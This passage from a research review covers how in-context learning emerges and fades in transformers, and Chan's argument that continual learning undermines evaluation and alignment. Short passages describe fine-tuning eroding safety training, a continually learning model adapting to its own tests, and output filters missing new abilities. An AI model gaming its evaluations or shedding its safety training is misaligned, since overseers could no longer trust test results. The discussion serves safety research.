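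Musat's theorem explains why ICL may emerge late, but not why it would later disappear. Removing the training signal stops a circuit from growing, but some other pressure is needed to eliminate the circuit.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the change as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Networks start with a bias towards simple strategies, and a general rule is simpler than a long list of memorised tasks. The list fits the training data better, however, and this advantage counts for more as training goes on. ICL fades when

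(gain in fit from memorising) × (a factor that grows with training) > (cost of the extra complexity)

Adding tasks makes the list longer and reduces its advantage in fit. The time until ICL fades should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks, and the team's experiments largely confirmed this. Their full model, with only three fitted parameters, closely predicted the outputs of transformers on three artificial tasks throughout training. If memorising barely improves the fit, ICL should last indefinitely. The coopetition model gives a similar result when μ is zero, but Wurgaft and colleagues reached this prediction without examining circuits.

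Their results on network size look harder to reconcile with the 2023 ones, because wider MLPs led to more memorising, whereas wider embeddings had made ICL last longer. But a wider MLP mainly adds storage, while a wider embedding also enlarges the representation that ICL and IWL share. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) enlarged only the image encoder's output, from 64 numbers to 512, and compressed it back to 64 before the transformer. ICL almost disappeared and IWL improved. They then built a network that processes the context and the query along separate paths, and it did well at both ICL and IWL on artificial tasks. That result fits the idea that a shared representation causes at least part of the conflict between them.

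Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) use both learning speed and capacity to explain whether in-context learning lasts in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can predict the next state by counting transitions in the context, which also works for new chains, or by identifying which chain produced the sequence and recalling its probabilities. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised the chains first and never learned the counting method. With more chains, they learned to count first, but this method later faded.

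The more chains there were, the longer the general method lasted. The team estimate that above roughly 7,000 chains it would never fade, because the network could not store them all. On this account, the strategy that is faster to learn forms first, and ICL later fades only if the network has the capacity to memorise every chain. But Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. Settling the matter would take very long training runs, because extremely slow fading is hard to tell from no fading.

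Turnbull and Simon treat ICL as an early approximation of the memorising solution, so they see its fading as the end of a single process. They report the same pattern in transformers trained on their task. Their account fits the networks of Gibson and colleagues less well, because the two strategies used clearly different circuits in those networks.

### Does ICL fade in language models?

The main objection to all this work is that it used small networks and artificial tasks. Singh and colleagues said the lack of experiments on large language models was perhaps their most significant limitation. Their results also suggest that fading might be slow or absent in such models, because text has a large vocabulary with a Zipfian distribution and developers commonly use weight decay. Words also repeat exactly, as the images did when ICL persisted, although a worked example in a prompt rarely matches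 the new case word for word.

No test on language-model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) has yet shown the slow, lasting loss of ICL that occurred on Omniglot. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing for it in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models with published checkpoints. In one of their tests, which resembles the swapped-label test, the examples in the prompt label positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", and the model has to follow the examples instead of the usual meaning of the words.

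This ability appeared and disappeared during training. The swings were even clearer in a test where the answers in the examples happened to be 1, 2 and 3, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the series. OLMo3-32B, with 32 billion weights, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Accuracy on common benchmarks stayed stable.

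Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which prevails. This resembles the competition in Chan's small networks, but the swings are not transience, because the ability kept returning. The models had also trained on 9 to 90 times the amount of text usually estimated to be most efficient for their size. This is evidence against early fading in language models, but fading could still occur after much longer training, since web text is far harder to memorise than 32,000 drawings.

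In another model, ICL improved late in training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B ranked the correct answer first on 53% of prompts in an ICL test at the end of its main training stage. The released model did so on 69%. Between those two points, the developers changed the mixture of training data and averaged the weights of three runs, so the improvement may not come from longer training.

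Language models can lose some of their ability to use a context, as those of Malu and colleagues did after further training with randomly chosen examples. Those examples rarely helped with the task, so training did little to reinforce their use. On Omniglot, however, in-context learning faded even though the context always gave the answer.

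## What the work implies for predicting and evaluating models

Some abilities of language models appear suddenly, after a plateau in which the loss hardly falls. Developers and safety researchers would like to predict when this will happen. For in-context learning (ICL), Chan and her collaborators have shown that such a jump can hide smoother processes, and that its timing depends on the training data in regular ways. Chan has also argued that many current methods for testing and correcting models will fail once models keep learning after release.

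### Three smooth processes behind one jump

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labelled characters and a query. They reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so the network could solve the task only by in-context learning. For a long time it guessed between the two labels in the context and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped, accuracy rose to 99.99% and induction heads formed.

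To find the cause of the jump, the team used a method called clamping. They fixed part of the network's internal activity, from the start of training, at the values a working circuit would produce, and let the rest learn as usual. If the rest still learned abruptly, it probably contained several pieces that depended on one another.

Such pieces cause a plateau because improving one helps little until the others work. Suppose a circuit's usefulness is a × b × c and each factor starts at 0.1. Raising a to 0.2 adds only 0.001. If b and c were already 1, the same change would add 0.1, a hundred times as much.

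| Part fixed from the start | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous position | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Smooth |

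The team concluded that three processes interact, one for each job in the induction circuit: carrying items forward one position in the first layer, matching the query to the right place, and copying the label. Earlier work focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

The timing of the jump depended on copying as well as matching. More characters slowed only matching, more labels slowed only copying, and either change delayed the jump. In Chan's 2022 experiments, more characters favoured ICL by making memorising harder, but here the network could not solve the task by memorising.

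Each process alone took much less time to learn than the whole circuit. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could study how a change in the data affects each process without waiting for the whole circuit to form. They give the example of choosing a language model's vocabulary, since a larger one might slow copying. But clamping requires a detailed description of the finished circuit, so it can help predict when an ability will appear only if that ability has already been seen.

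The same experiments show that testing a network by removing its parts can be misleading. The second layer had eight heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other barely changed it. But the network reached 98% accuracy with the strongest head alone, and did about as well with only the other seven. A researcher who removed one head at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

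### How long the plateau lasts

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on which Chan advised, calculates the length of a plateau for a very simple network. The network receives T random vectors of d numbers each, and must learn to attend to the last one and apply a fixed transformation to it.

At first, the network spreads its attention evenly. With 512 vectors, the relevant one gets about 0.2% of the attention, so the weights that perform the transformation receive only a faint training signal. Attention receives no signal yet, because where the network attends makes no difference until those weights contain something useful. The weights therefore have to improve a little before attention can start to learn. After that, as each improves, it gives the other a clearer signal, and the loss falls quickly.

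The calculated wait is proportional to T × √d, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, it gets B times the initial attention, so T/B replaces T. This supports the earlier suggestion that burstiness speeds up the induction circuit by effectively shortening the context.

The team then trained ordinary transformers on associative recall, the task of looking up a token's partner in the context. The time needed to reach 5% accuracy closely followed

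plateau length = 0.55 × (number of tokens in the vocabulary)^0.79 × (number of pairs in the context)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the training time before the ability emerges by about 1.7, and doubling the number of pairs multiplies it by about 4.8. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the number of pairs has such a large effect because two layers have to learn precise attention patterns together.

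Repeating the query token within the context made the ability emerge up to four times as fast. Making two tokens more common across the training set made it emerge up to twice as fast, because the network learned to handle those two early and then attended to the right places for the others. Too much repetition led to overfitting. For example, when the query appears several times, a network can often succeed by answering with the most frequent value in the context. The distractor in Chan's 2022 design blocked this shortcut.

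These formulas were fitted to particular settings, and their exponents do not transfer to others. Doubling d multiplied the wait by about 1.4 in the simple network and by about 2.4 in a transformer trained on a more realistic version of the same task. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also mattered. The wait was much longer, and grew faster with difficulty, with plain gradient descent than with the commonly used Adam. The direction of each effect does carry over, so a developer could expect longer contexts to delay an induction circuit, but would need new experiments to estimate by how much.

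### Jumps that come with model size

The best-known sudden abilities appeared when researchers compared small language models with larger ones, which had usually also used more computation. Zucchet and colleagues leave open whether longer training or greater capacity explains those jumps. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation for the effect of size that again begins with the data. In their simplified setting, a network of width N can hold N features, and the best solution keeps the N with the highest utility:

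utility = frequency of the task × contribution of the feature to that task

Suppose task A makes up 95% of the data and task B the other 5%, and within each task the successive features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of A then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the first feature of B has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all for A and learns nothing about B, however long it trains, though it could learn B if B were the only task. A network with room for five also learns the first feature of B.

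Huang and colleagues also observed this during training. Small networks learned a little about a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it as updates for common tasks overwrote it. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so the updates for those tasks were weak and knowledge of the rare task could accumulate. The team found the same pattern in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, trained on ordinary text with invented tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

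So a threshold in model size can also result from the training data, at least when the experimenter has built the tasks and knows their frequencies. No such list of tasks and features exists for web text, and researchers cannot yet use the utility formula to predict what the next large model will be able to do.

### Learning from the context and learning from training

Knowing when ICL will appear is not enough to predict how a model will generalise from what it reads. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, studied this with a classic test from psychology. Suppose a learner is told that a red circle and a red square are both "dax" and a blue square is "wug", and must then name a blue circle. Colour alone explains all three examples, so a learner who looks for a simple rule answers "wug". A learner who compares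 whole examples has no clear answer, because the blue circle shares one feature with the red circle and one with the blue square.

Small transformers followed the rule when they had learned the examples in their weights, but gave the two answers equally often when the examples were in the context. A language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule in context, while one with a billion hardly did. Small transformers also learned to follow rules in context when trained on sequences that required it. The small transformers' initial failure to follow the rule in context was therefore a poor guide to large language models.

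In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a large language model. Chan was one of three joint first authors. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of documents. Then they asked it questions that required an inference from those facts.

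The gap between in-context learning (ICL) and fine-tuning was widest for reversals. For instance, the documents stated that Daphne Barrington was the director of a certain film, and the model had to name the director from the description. The model was nearly always right with the documents in its prompt and almost never right after fine-tuning, because it then chose names that had appeared as answers in training. ICL also did much better on syllogisms, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

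The advantage was smaller in a richer dataset, where nonsense words replaced the names and properties of 110 real categories of animals and objects. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals there, perhaps because related facts supported the same conclusion. ICL barely helped for categories about which the model had learned only one fact.

Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap by having a model draw inferences from the documents in context, then adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model often did better than the model that had the documents in its prompt.

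Evaluation results depend on whether a model gets information from its prompt or from training. A developer who tests a model with a manual in its prompt learns little about what the model could do after training on the manual. This difference will matter more if models begin to update their weights with new information after release.

Ku, Griffiths and Chan, in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers* (2026), connect whether a model learns in its weights or in context to how predictable the environment is. Genetic evolution adapts a species to features of its environment that stay stable over generations, while a changing environment favours learning within a lifetime. By analogy, learning in weights suits stable facts and ICL suits changing ones.

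### When a model keeps learning after release

Continual learning keeps updating a model as new data arrive, including after release. Chan set out its consequences in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 keynote that she updated for talks at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. She sees it as desirable because a model could specialise, keep up with a changing world and retain what it learns, whereas whatever it learns through ICL is lost when the conversation ends. But she argues that once models change in use, "much of AI evaluation and alignment goes out the window".

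Her first case is the model card, a developer's report on a model's tests and known risks. Developers test one fixed model before release, using benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. If the model then changes, the results may no longer hold. Her second case is alignment by reinforcement learning, in which people or other models rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The tests and this training are both too expensive to repeat after every update.

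To show the scale of the problem, Chan imagines that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. In another scenario, half the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

Chan treats fine-tuning as a weak form of continual learning, and fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can already weaken a model's safety training. In an example she credits to Jack Morris, training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on a small amount of web text made it behave like a "base" model again, one that continues text without the habits of an assistant. Frequent testing may also lead a model that keeps learning to adapt to the tests themselves, especially if the results feed back into its training.

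Chan names two methods that might still work. One is to run classifiers that flag harmful inputs or outputs while the model is in use. Some of these use the model's internal activity and perform about as well as a separate language model with a fraction of the compute. The other is metamorphic testing, which checks whether an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and a tester can check this after the laws change without a new list of correct answers. Chan says neither method has yet been applied to continual learning and that they are probably insufficient. Metamorphic tests also miss consistent errors, so a car that ignores a red light both by day and by night would pass.

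### Stable core beliefs

For a more lasting solution, Chan turns to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured a person's beliefs as a web. Beliefs near the edge change easily with experience, but people are reluctant to give up the much better supported ones near the centre, such as the rules of logic. Chan puts fundamental values at the centre too. She asks whether a model could have a similar core that stays stable while its other beliefs change.

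Some existing techniques point in this direction, such as elastic weight consolidation, which slows changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. Chan also draws on the neuroscience finding that the cortex usually takes in new information gradually, but can do so quickly when the information fits what a person already knows. She suggests that neural networks may already have something like a core, and cites research in which fine-tuning added only shallow "wrappers" around existing circuits.

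Developers add most alignment after pretraining, so alignment may itself be one of the shallow layers. GPT-OSS-20b lost its assistant habits easily, which fits this reading. If so, protecting a model's core would do little good unless developers first found a way to put the right values into it. A well-protected core would also be hard to correct if its values were wrong. Chan leaves open how to ensure that the inner beliefs are the right ones and how flexible a model's values should be.

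She says that if researchers solve continual learning "in the right ways", they could avoid these problems. Forgetting knowledge and losing values are closely related failures, so a method that prevents the first might also prevent the second. But a company can measure success by how well a model learns new tasks and retains old skills, and a model could do well on both without retaining its values.

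In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues identify a similar problem but propose a different solution. They would let a model learn through long simulated interactions before release, pause it at intervals to test it, and use the results to train monitors that forecast how deployed copies will change. They count ICL and stored memories as continual learning, so in their view the problem already affects current chatbots. They also explain that output filters are not enough because a model may acquire a new ability that the filter misses or catches too late.

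Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two ways their plan could fail. Tiny differences in experience might lead to very different behaviour, as tiny differences in the atmosphere lead to different weather. Or a model might settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the simulations. They recommend that developers design learning methods that are easier to forecast and include ways to pause or undo learning.

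### Can in-context learning reduce forgetting?

In her 2026 ICML talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan connected her earlier research to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. She hypothesizes that a model that is good at in-context learning can work out from the context which task it faces, so that training can change the weights in a more targeted way.

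For example, suppose a model has learned that "MS" in medical notes means multiple sclerosis, and then trains on notes from a ward where it means morphine sulphate. If the model can recognise the ward from the rest of the note, it can learn the new meaning for that ward and keep the old one elsewhere. Otherwise, the new meaning may replace the old one. The talk's abstract mentions new results but gives no figures, and there appears to be no published paper yet, so the size of the effect is unknown.

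ICL also has a forgetting problem. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that when several tasks follow one another in a single context, later tasks interfere with earlier ones even though no weights change. The interference is worse when the tasks are similar, and a longer context does not eliminate it. This is compatible with Chan's hypothesis, which concerns forgetting in the weights, but it means that moving more learning into the context would not remove interference altogether.

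Chan's frequent co-author Andrew Lampinen thinks the field has worried too much about forgetting. Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) points out that developers train language models in several very different stages, which could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the last. Scale and pretraining have greatly reduced interference. Lampinen thinks the larger gap between models and people is in cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but a language model that masters a task in context has no general way to carry that skill into later conversations.

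Chan agrees that forgetting has become less of a problem in large models. Lampinen's essay is not mainly about evaluation or alignment, but he suggests in it that researchers may need to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns in context and what it stores in its weights, which is relevant to both. Evaluators now have a fixed set of weights to test because of that boundary, and Chan's problem would be harder to solve without it.

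### Reinforcement learning and the reach of pretraining statistics

In *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, Chan disputes the view that language models have no real understanding. She traces that view to a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable and learns the patterns of human messages without knowing what they refer to.

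Chan replies that much of a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. "Justice" refers to no object, and someone can largely understand "postage stamp" through "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Models trained only on text also reproduce much of the structure of human colour perception. She accepts that current models are less grounded than people in fundamental ways.

Chan also argues that training has changed since 2020. Predicting text is now only part of it. Reinforcement learning is another major part, and it took up half of the training computation for xAI's Grok 4. In reinforcement learning, models try sequences of actions that never occurred in their pretraining data and receive rewards based on the results. Chan regards these rewards as a meaningful form of grounding.

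This argument raises a question about Chan's own research, although she does not draw the inference herself. In her experiments, the researchers fixed a dataset in advance and explained ICL by its statistics. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data, and the data change as the model does. The experiments on burstiness, transience and plateaus did not include reinforcement learning. It might strengthen an induction circuit that formed in pretraining, weaken it or build something else on top of it. Pretraining statistics alone may so explain less about current models than they did about GPT-3.
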